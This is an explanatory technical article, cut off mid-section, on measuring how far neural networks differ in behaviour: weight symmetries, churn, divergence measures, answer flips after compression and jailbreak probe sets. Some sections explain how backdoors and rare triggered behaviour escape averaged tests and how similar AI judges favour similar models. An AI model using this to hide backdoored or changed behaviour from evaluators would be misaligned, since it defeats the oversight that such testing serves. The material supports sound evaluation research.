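# Measuring functional distance between neural networks

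## Why distance between weights does not measure distance between behaviours

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or codes for the words of a prompt. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums the products, adds further weights, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible label or a probability for each possible next word. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on the training data.

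Developers who retrain, compress or fine-tune a network need to know how much the new network differs from the old one. They can measure parameter distance, which is how far apart the two sets of weights are. This is usually the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. It takes little compute because it needs no inputs. But developers mostly want to know the functional distance, which is how much the two networks differ in what they compute over a stated set or distribution of inputs. Parameter distance is a poor guide to functional distance because networks with very different weights can compute the same function, and a tiny change in weights can greatly change a network's behaviour on a few inputs.

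### Far apart in weights, identical in function

A network with four weights is enough to show the first case. Many networks use the nonlinear rule ReLU, written relu(z), which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by 0. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁x) + a₂·relu(w₂x)

Network A has hidden weights (1, 2) and output weights (3, 1), and network B has hidden weights (2, 1) and output weights (1, 3). For positive x, A computes 3x + 2x and B computes 2x + 3x, so both give 5x. For negative x, both give 0. The two networks compute the same function, but their weights differ by 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the parameter distance is √10, or about 3.16.

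Network B is network A with its two neurons listed in the other order. A layer of d neurons has d! possible orderings (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*). Ten neurons have about 3.6 million orderings, and the number for 512 neurons has more than 1,100 digits.

ReLU networks have a second symmetry, rescaling. Because relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for any positive α, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α does not change what the network computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that rescaling works for any activation function with this property, while reordering works for all activation functions. Rescaling the first neuron of A with α = 100 changes its weights from 1 and 3 to 100 and 0.03.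 The network still computes 5x, but its parameters are now a distance of about 99 from where they started. Increasing α can make this distance as large as one likes.

Undoing the symmetries before measuring the distance partly solves the problem. For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports a proof that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary. (The toy network is such a case, so hidden weights (1, 1) with output weights (2, 3) would also give 5x.) Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, has since classified the single-layer case completely. Deeper networks can have further "hidden" symmetries that neither operation captures. A network can also change size without changing its function.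 *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes adding an idle neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Even perfect alignment would not fix the opposite failure, in which two networks have almost identical weights but behave differently.

### Close in weights, different on a few inputs

Suppose a network contains the unit 100·relu(x − b), which outputs 0 until x passes the threshold b and then rises steeply. Moving b from 10 to 9.9 gives a parameter distance of 0.1, about a thirtieth of the distance between A and B. The move does not change the output when x is below 9.9, but raises it by 100 × 0.1 = 10 when x is above 10, with a short ramp in between. If one input in 100,000 lies above 10 and the rest lie below 9.9, the mean change in output is 10/100,000, or 0.0001.

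Real networks have a less contrived version of this. *Not all solutions are created equal* counts any edit to the first layer that acts only on directions absent from the input data as a function-preserving change. For example, if the corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every image in a dataset, the network always multiplies the weights on that pixel by zero, so changing them does not affect its outputs on that dataset. The same edit can change the output for an image with a lit corner pixel, so the original and edited networks are only guaranteed to compute the same function on the inputs in the dataset.

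### The three choices in a functional distance

A functional distance therefore has to state which inputs it covers and how it combines them. The general form is

D(f, g) = A[ d(f(x), g(x)) ], with x drawn from P

Here d is the difference on a single input, such as the absolute difference between two numbers, or 1 when two classifiers predict different labels and 0 when they agree. P is the reference distribution, meaning the inputs used for the comparison. A is the aggregation, the rule that combines the per-input differences into one number, such as the mean, standard deviation or maximum. If d is the 0-or-1 difference, P is a test set and A is the mean, the formula gives the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two classifiers predict different labels.

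For the toy networks, with the reference distribution just described, the numbers are these:

| Change to the weights | Parameter distance | Mean output difference | Standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two neurons | 3.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescale one neuron by 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the threshold from 10 to 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 10 |

Moving the threshold shows up in the maximum difference between outputs but barely affects the mean difference. In practice, the maximum is taken over a finite sample, and a sample of 10,000 random inputs would miss the region above 10 about nine times in ten.

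Every method that compares outputs is some choice of d, P and A. Other methods compare activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers compute on the way to the output. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey both kinds of method in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. They explain that if two networks differ in their outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes only from the final layer, but that networks can also reach similar outputs through dissimilar activations. They also warn that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy.

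### Loss along the straight line between two networks

Some researchers interpolate linearly between the weights of two networks and measure the loss along the way, which is a subtler comparison than distance. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along this line, relative to the two networks themselves. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier is close to zero. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used classification error instead of loss and in practice treated a rise of under 2% as no barrier.

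Two networks that compute the same function can have a barrier of higher error between them. The network halfway between A and B has hidden weights (1.5, 1.5) and output weights (2, 2), so it computes 6x. If the right answer is 5x, this midpoint is wrong even though A and B are both correct.

Konda (2026) found this on a larger scale in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*. Konda trained 50 small transformers, each with a different random seed, on a number theory task. Given 128 numbers computed from an elliptic curve, the network had to decide whether the curve has rank 0 or rank 1. On average, two networks gave the same answer for 99.2% of the test curves, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%. For each of the 1,225 pairs, Konda then evaluated 21 evenly spaced points on the line between their weights and defined the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy among them. The barriers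 ran from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556. On average, then, the worst network on a line was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing on a nearly even two-way choice.

Konda did not align the neurons before mixing the weights, so symmetries like those above would be expected to produce large barriers. Two networks that are each about 99.1% accurate on a two-way choice can disagree on at most about 1.8% of cases. A typical pair of Konda's networks disagreed on 0.8%, or about 100 of some 12,460 test curves, so the two shared roughly half their mistakes. Konda's description, "near-identical", seems fair for curves like those in the training data, the only kind the comparison covers.

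Aligning the neurons first lowers many barriers, but any remaining barrier is hard to interpret. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how sensitive training is to small perturbations, gives two possible explanations: the networks learned different functions, or the search failed to find the right reordering of neurons.

Low loss along the line between two networks is some evidence that they behave alike, but it does not guarantee that they do. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, tested this on small networks that read handwritten digits. They made two copies of a partly trained network and continued training each with the data in a different order. (Linear mode connectivity usually needs either a shared start of this kind or aligned neurons, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026).) Most of these sibling pairs had low loss along the whole line, and their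 functions stayed closer together than those of independently trained networks. On test images, however, the outputs could change appreciably along the line while loss and classification error held steady. Lanzillotta and Hofmann call these experiments, which covered 31 sibling pairs, preliminary.

Two networks can have the same loss but different outputs, because the loss reduces all the outputs to one number. With squared error, if a network fits its targets exactly, a change in the outputs raises the loss by the square of that change, so a shift of 0.03 raises it by only 0.0009. If the fit is imperfect, the outputs can change without changing the loss. For example, a prediction that was 0.1 too high can become 0.1 too low.

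Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports a related result, first published in 2022, about groups of networks that share their early training. Mixtures of the networks in such a group had lower loss than the networks themselves. But when the networks fitted the training data imperfectly, the share of examples that all of them got right was well below the accuracy of any single network. Adding a network to the group can lower this share but never raise it, so it should not be read as the rate at which pairs of networks disagree.

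In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 several times with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Straight lines between the weights of the fine-tuned versions crossed barriers of higher loss. They then trained curved paths that lowered or avoided these barriers. Along the curved paths, the probabilities that the model gave to the answers of a multiple-choice question shifted. Some of this variation was by design, because they initialised the curves to encourage diversity and in some runs added a training term that rewarded differing predictions.

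*Flat oceans* also shows how much flatness depends on the inputs used to measure it. Lanzillotta and Hofmann computed directions in weight space along which the outputs on a given set of images stay constant, or nearly so. In networks with 64 neurons per layer, the median distance the weights could move along such a direction before the outputs changed noticeably was about 300 times that for a generic direction. When they computed the directions from only 1,000 images, outputs on those images stayed constant over the first part of the move, while outputs on other images began to change immediately. This difference was smaller with more data. For networks trained on 60,000 images, with directions computed from 10,000 of them, between 93.8% and 99.0% of the hidden-layer directions still left the outputs unchanged to first order when 10,000 new images were added. Most also did so on photographs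 of house numbers and on pure noise. This suggests that the directions stay flat on typical new inputs, but none of these images were chosen to make the outputs change.

### Rare, out-of-distribution, adversarial and backdoor inputs

An input is rare if it seldom comes up under the reference distribution, like an x above 10 in the threshold example. It is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the inputs the network trained on, as with a scan from a new type of machine or a prompt in a language that the training data barely covered. Klabunde and colleagues note that such inputs tend to amplify functional differences. An adversarial input is one built or chosen to make a model fail. Jailbreaks, for example, are prompts written to get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger,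 such as a particular phrase or a small mark in the corner of an image. An input containing the trigger is called a backdoor input. These categories overlap. For example, a trigger phrase is rare in ordinary use and becomes adversarial when someone types it on purpose.

Safety-relevant behaviour tends to be concentrated on such inputs because developers will probably notice dangerous answers to common questions in ordinary testing and train the behaviour away. The failures that remain are disproportionately ones that ordinary inputs do not trigger. Backdoors are hidden deliberately, since whoever plants one wants the model to pass its tests. Some safety-relevant behaviour, such as flattering users, does occur on everyday prompts, and an average over those prompts can reflect a change in it.

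An attacker does not draw inputs from the distribution that the tester used. With the moved threshold, the mean change over ordinary inputs was 0.0001. But an attacker who knows where the threshold lies will send an x above 10 every time, and the mean change over those inputs is 10.

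## Prediction disagreement and churn on ordinary inputs

The simplest functional distance between two classifiers is the disagreement rate. Over N test inputs it is

disagreement = (1/N) · Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ) ]

where 1[ ] counts 1 for each input on which the predicted labels differ. Computing it takes only the two sets of predictions, not the correct answers. When g is a retrained or updated version of f, researchers usually call the same quantity churn. Developers tend to measure it on a test set that resembles the training data, so it mostly reflects behaviour on ordinary inputs.

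### Limits set by the error rates

Two networks can only disagree on an input if at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. It also cannot be smaller than the difference between those rates. If f errs on 8% of inputs and g on 5%, then on at least 3% of inputs f must be wrong while g is right. With error rates e₁ and e₂,

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(e₁ + e₂, 1)

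Two classifiers with 95% accuracy can disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 10%, if they never err on the same input. If their errors are independent and the task has only two labels, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of inputs. With more labels, they can also disagree when both are wrong, which adds at most 0.25 percentage points.

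A low disagreement rate between two very accurate models is thus partly a matter of arithmetic. Klabunde and colleagues describe a normalised version that places the observed rate between its two limits:

normalised disagreement = (disagreement − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For Konda's elliptic-curve transformers, with 0.8% disagreement out of a possible 1.8%, the normalised figure is about 0.44.

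### Comparing probabilities instead of labels

Most classifiers output a probability for every label, but the disagreement rate compares only the most probable labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give two examples of what this leaves out. Outputs of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) are almost the same but count as a disagreement. Outputs of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) count as an agreement, although one model is nearly certain and the other is nearly guessing.

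Three common measures compare the full distributions p and q that two models give for one input:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The sums run over all labels y, or over all possible next tokens (pieces of text) for a language model, and the researcher then averages the result over inputs. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. It becomes very large when q gives almost no probability to something that p considers likely, and it has no upper limit. Swapping p and q changes its value. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it runs from 0 to 1. The two examples come out like this:

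| Outputs | Same label? | KL | JSD | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) | No | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) | Yes | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

All three measures rank the pairs in the opposite order to the disagreement rate. They can detect a change before it alters any label, but their averages also shrink as models become more accurate. This is because two models that both put most of their probability on the right answer can't differ much in the probabilities they assign.

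### Correcting for agreement by chance

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues devised in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, deals with accuracy directly. It starts from the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, c_obs. It then subtracts the share one would expect from two models with the same accuracies a₁ and a₂ but independent errors:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

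error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two models with 95% accuracy, c_exp is 0.905. On a two-label task, disagreement of 9.5% gives an error consistency of 0, disagreement of 5% gives 0.47, and perfect agreement gives 1. Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ, and does not use the models' predicted probabilities.

Goel and colleagues built CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix both problems for multiple-choice questions. It has the same outer formula but redefines the two terms:

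c_obs = average over questions of Σ p(o)·q(o)

c_exp = p̄·q̄ + (1 − p̄)(1 − q̄) · average of 1/(n − 1)

Here o runs over the answer options, n is the number of options, and p̄ and q̄ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The new c_obs is how often the models would agree if each sampled its answers from its own probabilities. The new c_exp is the same quantity for two independent models that put probabilities p̄ and q̄ on the correct option and spread the rest evenly over the other options.

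A model compared with itself need not score 1 on CAPA, so CAPA is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a model always gives 0.6 to the correct one of four options and splits the remaining 0.4 evenly. Two copies of it have c_obs = 0.36 + 3 × 0.133² = 0.413, and c_exp is also 0.413, so CAPA is 0 even though the two functions are identical. Scores rise as models become more confident, even if their similarity is otherwise unchanged. When using CAPA to check whether an update altered a model, it helps to look at the disagreement rate or TV as well.

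Goel and colleagues used CAPA mainly to test whether better language models make more similar mistakes. They took question-by-question results on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, for 130 models from a public leaderboard, and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. Then they computed each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

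Growing confidence could in principle explain this rise in similarity, but probably not all of it. Error consistency, which uses no probabilities, rose too, and so did a version of CAPA that counts only each model's top answer. Jensen-Shannon divergence showed no clear trend. Goel and colleagues also checked whether stronger models are alike merely because they can answer harder questions, and found similarity only slightly higher on the hardest ones.

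Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to make models more alike. Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, two 7–8 billion-parameter models from different developers, had a CAPA of 0.04 in their base versions and 0.17 in their instruction-tuned versions. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may be tuning on similar data. The 130 models are from the Llama 3.3 generation or earlier, so the result does not show how alike the strongest models of 2026 are.

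Similar mistakes matter most when one model supervises another. In the same work, nine language models judged whether other models' free-text answers were right or wrong. Judges gave higher marks to models with which they had higher CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real differences in accuracy, since better models also tend to have higher CAPA with good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

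### Churn between retrained networks

Interpreting any of these numbers requires knowing how much networks differ when nobody has changed anything on purpose. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured this seed baseline for image classifiers in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. For each of several datasets, they trained ten networks with the same architecture, data and settings but different random choices. The datasets included CIFAR-10 (small photos in 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photos in 1,000 classes). The last two columns split the test images by whether one network of the pair had classified them correctly.

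| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn | Churn on correct predictions | Churn on incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |

Accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs. Churn was about half of its maximum (the sum of the two error rates) on both CIFAR datasets and about a third on ImageNet, so the networks shared many of their mistakes but far from all. On CIFAR-10, a network misclassified 6% of the images, yet those images accounted for more than half of the churn.

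Near-ties explain only part of the churn. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also computed a "surrogate churn", which divides each network's probabilities by its largest one and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks. It was 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet, so the probabilities themselves differed a good deal.

They then removed the sources of randomness one at a time, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Churn fell from 8.0% to 5.7% when all runs began from the same initial weights, but only to 7.9% when they shared only the order of the data. Fixing both eliminated churn on ordinary processors. On graphics processors, which developers use for nearly all serious training, 3.7% remained because their computations are not exactly repeatable, and the weights diverged within 100 training steps. So even training the same network twice with the same initial weights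 and data order can leave a baseline churn of several percent.

Churn was lowest when two networks were trained side by side with a penalty for predicting different probabilities, and only one was kept. Churn between separate runs of this procedure fell to 4.3% on CIFAR-10, 17.7% on CIFAR-100 and 11.5% on ImageNet, and accuracy rose slightly. Adding a term that rewards confident predictions lowered churn a little further.

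Developers often retrain because they have new data, so the training examples differ as well as the seeds. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied this case on nine chemistry benchmarks, where a network predicts, for example, whether a molecule is toxic or blocks a particular enzyme. They trained ten networks per benchmark, each on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the training set with repeats allowed and equal to it in size. Two such samples have about 40% of the training set in common. On average, the accuracies of two networks differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, while their predictions differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules.

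Three popular techniques for stabilising predictions did not consistently reduce churn. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample from different seeds, averaging predictions while randomly switching neurons off, and averaging the weights from late in training changed churn by between −22% and +13%. All three smooth out randomness in the weights but don't change the training sample. Bagging, which averages five networks each trained on a different bootstrap sample, cut churn by 40% to 54% on every benchmark without reducing accuracy, though it takes five times the compute.

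Prastalo and Jablonka's own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together on different bootstrap samples and penalises them when their predicted probabilities diverge. Compared with bagging two networks, which takes the same compute, it lowered churn by a further 45% in the median case. It also lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The penalty strength that worked for small networks trained from scratch cut accuracy by 26 points in a large pretrained image network, but a much weaker penalty avoided the loss.

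They found that on the three most imbalanced benchmarks, predictions for the less common class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common one. The overall churn rate doesn't show this difference. Splitting the test set by class does, but only because the tester knows which groups to look at. They also point out that churn doesn't distinguish a model that is consistently wrong from one that is consistently right. If every retrained network has the same dangerous response to the same unusual input, churn on that input is zero.

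### Answers that flip when developers compress or update a language model

Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, and pruning sets some of the weights to zero. They usually check the result by comparing accuracy before and after, which can hide a lot of movement in both directions. Write *lost* for the share of questions that the old model answers correctly and the new one does not, and *gained* for the reverse. Then

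change in accuracy = gained − lost

flips = gained + lost

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, give the example of a model that has 75% accuracy before and after quantisation, although 30% of its answers have flipped, 15% from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right. They propose reporting correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right, which is 60% here. If both models have accuracy a, correctness agreement can range from max(0, 2a − 1) to a, so at 60% accuracy it can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

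In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantisation schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only the scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused negligible flips. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise it by 43% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU.

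Random damage to a model turns roughly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though a four-option question has three wrong options. Dutta and colleagues explain that a model's wrong answers tend to be the ones it was least sure of, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. When they quantised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 4 bits, 5.0% of its correct MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Somewhat more than a third of the wrong answers that change become correct.

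This explanation also gives a reason not to worry about flips, since many of them would be close calls. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone may be enough if the benchmark closely matches the intended use. But GPT-4 and the researchers themselves judged compressed models with many flips to be noticeably worse in open-ended conversation.

They recommended KL alongside flips, and on MMLU the two had a rank correlation of 0.98. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, has since shown where that relationship fails to hold. Felicio used nine kinds of disturbance, including compression, to make 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Felicio then ran each original and its copy on the same fixed texts and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. Here a flip means that the most likely token changed, whether or not it was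 right.

For any one model on one collection of texts, the share of predictions that flipped grew roughly with the square root of KL. If a disturbance shifts the model's scores by a small amount ε, the gap between its top two tokens changes in proportion to ε, and so does the share of flips. KL is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so for small ε it grows with ε², and its square root grows in proportion to ε, as the share of flips does.

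Averaging KL can give the same result for many small changes as for one large change. The mean is 0.01 if 100 tokens each have a KL of 0.01, and also if one token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have 0. Because texts differ in how concentrated the changes are, the number of flips for a given √KL varied fourfold across models and texts. TV does not have this problem. The flip rate divided by the mean TV had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

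This matters when comparing two published figures. Felicio compared copies from different models and different texts, in pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL was lower for the copy with more flips in 10.8% of these pairs, and TV was lower for that copy in 1.3%. For a single model on a single collection of texts, KL almost always ranked the copies correctly. In a further test of three models outside the main study, the ratio stayed in the expected band for 37 of 38 checkpoints, though for one of the models it typically dropped to about 0.91 on code.

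The near one-to-one relationship holds because compression disturbs a model's scores much as random noise would. Felicio warns that fine-tuning might not behave this way, and a backdoor is very unlike random noise. Flips also don't measure harm. In one comparison, two pruning methods produced the same KL and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered the model's accuracy on maths problems by 33 points and the other raised it by 5.

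Probabilities can also shift in a consistent direction before many answers change. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, quantised a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Only 265 of 9,000 answers (2.9%) flipped, and accuracy barely changed. But the underlying scores could move towards those the model gives when an average image replaces the real one, which suggests that the model was relying less on the picture.

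Updates to a new version cause flips too, and users notice the losses more than the gains. Researchers call a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as lost answers divided by the old model's accuracy:

negative flip rate = P( new model wrong | old model right )

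One study compared successive releases of open models such as Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. On a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed between 10 and 17 that the previous version had solved. In one multiple-choice example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

Sheng and Lu tried to predict such losses without knowing the right answers. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. Comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder maths and code. No signal worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The differences between signals on code are uncertain because each update produced few flips. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative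 flips are most likely when an update adds new classes, and presents a training method that reduces them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Rare differences in a random test

All these measures average over inputs, and ordinary test sets contain few rare ones. Suppose two models behave identically except on a set of inputs that has probability r under the reference distribution. A random test of n items contains at least one such input with probability

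1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of including one, n has to be about 3/r.

| How often the models differ | Chance that 10,000 items include a case | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 3 million |

Running both models on even 300,000 items may be feasible for a classifier, and it requires no labels. But this calculation assumes that the two models agree everywhere else, so that a single disagreement is enough to reveal the difference.

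Retrained networks do not agree everywhere else. Take a seed baseline of 5% disagreement, slightly below what Bhojanapalli and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. A test of 10,000 items then produces about 500 disagreements, with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) = 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

The rare difference raises the expected disagreement rate from 5% to about 5.001%, an increase about 200 times smaller than the standard error. Even if the tester knew the baseline exactly, the test would need about two billion items for the increase to reach two standard errors. If a rare case did appear in the test, it would be one of about 500 disagreements, and the count would not distinguish it from the others.

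Comparing probabilities does little to reveal a large change on rare inputs, because the measures are still averaged over all prompts. If, on one prompt in 100,000, the original model gives 99% probability to starting a refusal and the altered model gives it one in a million, KL on that prompt is about 13.6 and TV is 0.99. But this adds only 0.00014 to the average KL and 0.00001 to the average TV. Felicio's models had a median KL of 0.108 after simple rounding to 4 bits, about 800 times the KL added by the refusal change. Correcting for chance does not help either, since it rescales the average without changing which inputs go into it.

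Baseline disagreement is lower when the two models are closely related, such as a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy, so a tester can inspect individual disagreements. The tester will still miss a difference if none of the test inputs reveal it. Testers can choose inputs deliberately, such as a set of jailbreak prompts, or use methods designed to estimate very small probabilities.

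## Fixed probe sets of stress tests and jailbreak prompts

A probe set is a fixed set of inputs that testers choose to reveal a particular behaviour, such as a few thousand jailbreak prompts. Using one changes only the reference distribution in the formula for functional distance. Suppose two models disagree on every prompt of one kind and on no others, and that kind makes up 0.001% of ordinary prompts. If it makes up half of a probe set, the models disagree on 50% of the set, and a few dozen prompts are enough to show the difference. However, testers have to know beforehand which kind of prompt to collect.

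### Equal test scores, different strategies

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The network decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test pairs, every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

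McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a probe set for shortcuts. A network can do well on MNLI by answering "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. This shortcut fails on HANS pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. On pairs with subject and object swapped, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. The networks with the lowest and highest accuracy must disagree on at least 66% of these pairs, because disagreement cannot be smaller than the difference in error rates. On MNLI, the average disagreement was 6.9%.

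Swapped pairs are one of five kinds of item in HANS's category of misleading word overlap, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across the networks. The networks were reasonably consistent on the other five categories. Averaging over all six would shrink a 50-point difference in one category to about 8 points, so probe sets need separate scores for each kind of item.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether the weights of these 100 networks show which strategy each one learned. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs along the straight line between every two networks, and from it computed the convexity gap. This is the highest loss barrier between any two points u and v on the line:

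convexity gap = max over u, v of barrier(u, v)

The networks fell into two clusters, with small gaps within clusters and large gaps between them. Networks in the smaller cluster mostly treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while those in the larger one were sensitive to syntax. Cluster membership predicted accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS, even though Juneja and colleagues found the clusters without using any HANS pairs. They found similar clusters in networks trained to recognise duplicate questions and ungrammatical sentences. Researchers have since used the HANS networks to test representational measures too, as in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

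Euclidean distance between the weights behaved much like the convexity gap, so parameter distance carried information about behaviour here. This is probably because all 100 networks started from the same pretrained weights, which leaves little room for reordered neurons to inflate the distance. The clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary test performance, so they may not reflect strategy alone. Without HANS, the clusters would not have shown that one group of networks was ignoring word order.

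### Behaviour profiles

A classifier gives one label per input, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers therefore sample several replies to each prompt and count how many show the behaviour of interest. With k replies to prompt i, the response rate is

pᵢ = (replies to prompt i that show the behaviour) / k

The list of these rates, p₁ to pₙ, is the model's behaviour profile. For jailbreak prompts, the behaviour is usually failing to refuse. People can read only a small share of the replies, so another language model, called the judge, labels them.

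*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much a model's refusals vary when it is given the same request repeatedly. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five sampling seeds. Temperature controls the amount of randomness in the choice of each token. A sampling seed fixes those random choices and, unlike a training seed, has no effect on the weights. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the replies received more than one label.

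Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, the label changed on 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to small irregularities in GPU arithmetic and to the judge's inconsistency. The variation was concentrated on requests where the right answer is debatable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text had fewer than 16 of 20 replies with the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did.

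A comparison based on one reply per prompt can show differences between a model and itself. If a model complies with a prompt half the time, then half the time one of two sampled replies will comply and the other won't. Sampling 20 replies per prompt reduces the standard error of a compliance rate near 0.5 to 0.11.

One way to compare two profiles p and q is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √( Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(qᵢ − q̄)² )

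where p̄ and q̄ are the mean rates. It is 1 if the prompts that work best on one model are also the ones that work best on the other, in the same proportions, and about 0 if the two profiles are unrelated. It does not depend on how often the models fail overall. If one model complies exactly 20 percentage points more often than the other on every prompt, r is still 1, so testers need to compare the mean rates as well.

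### Correcting for sampling noise

Because each rate comes from a limited number of replies, even two identical models have a correlation below 1. A correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates what the correlation would be without this noise:

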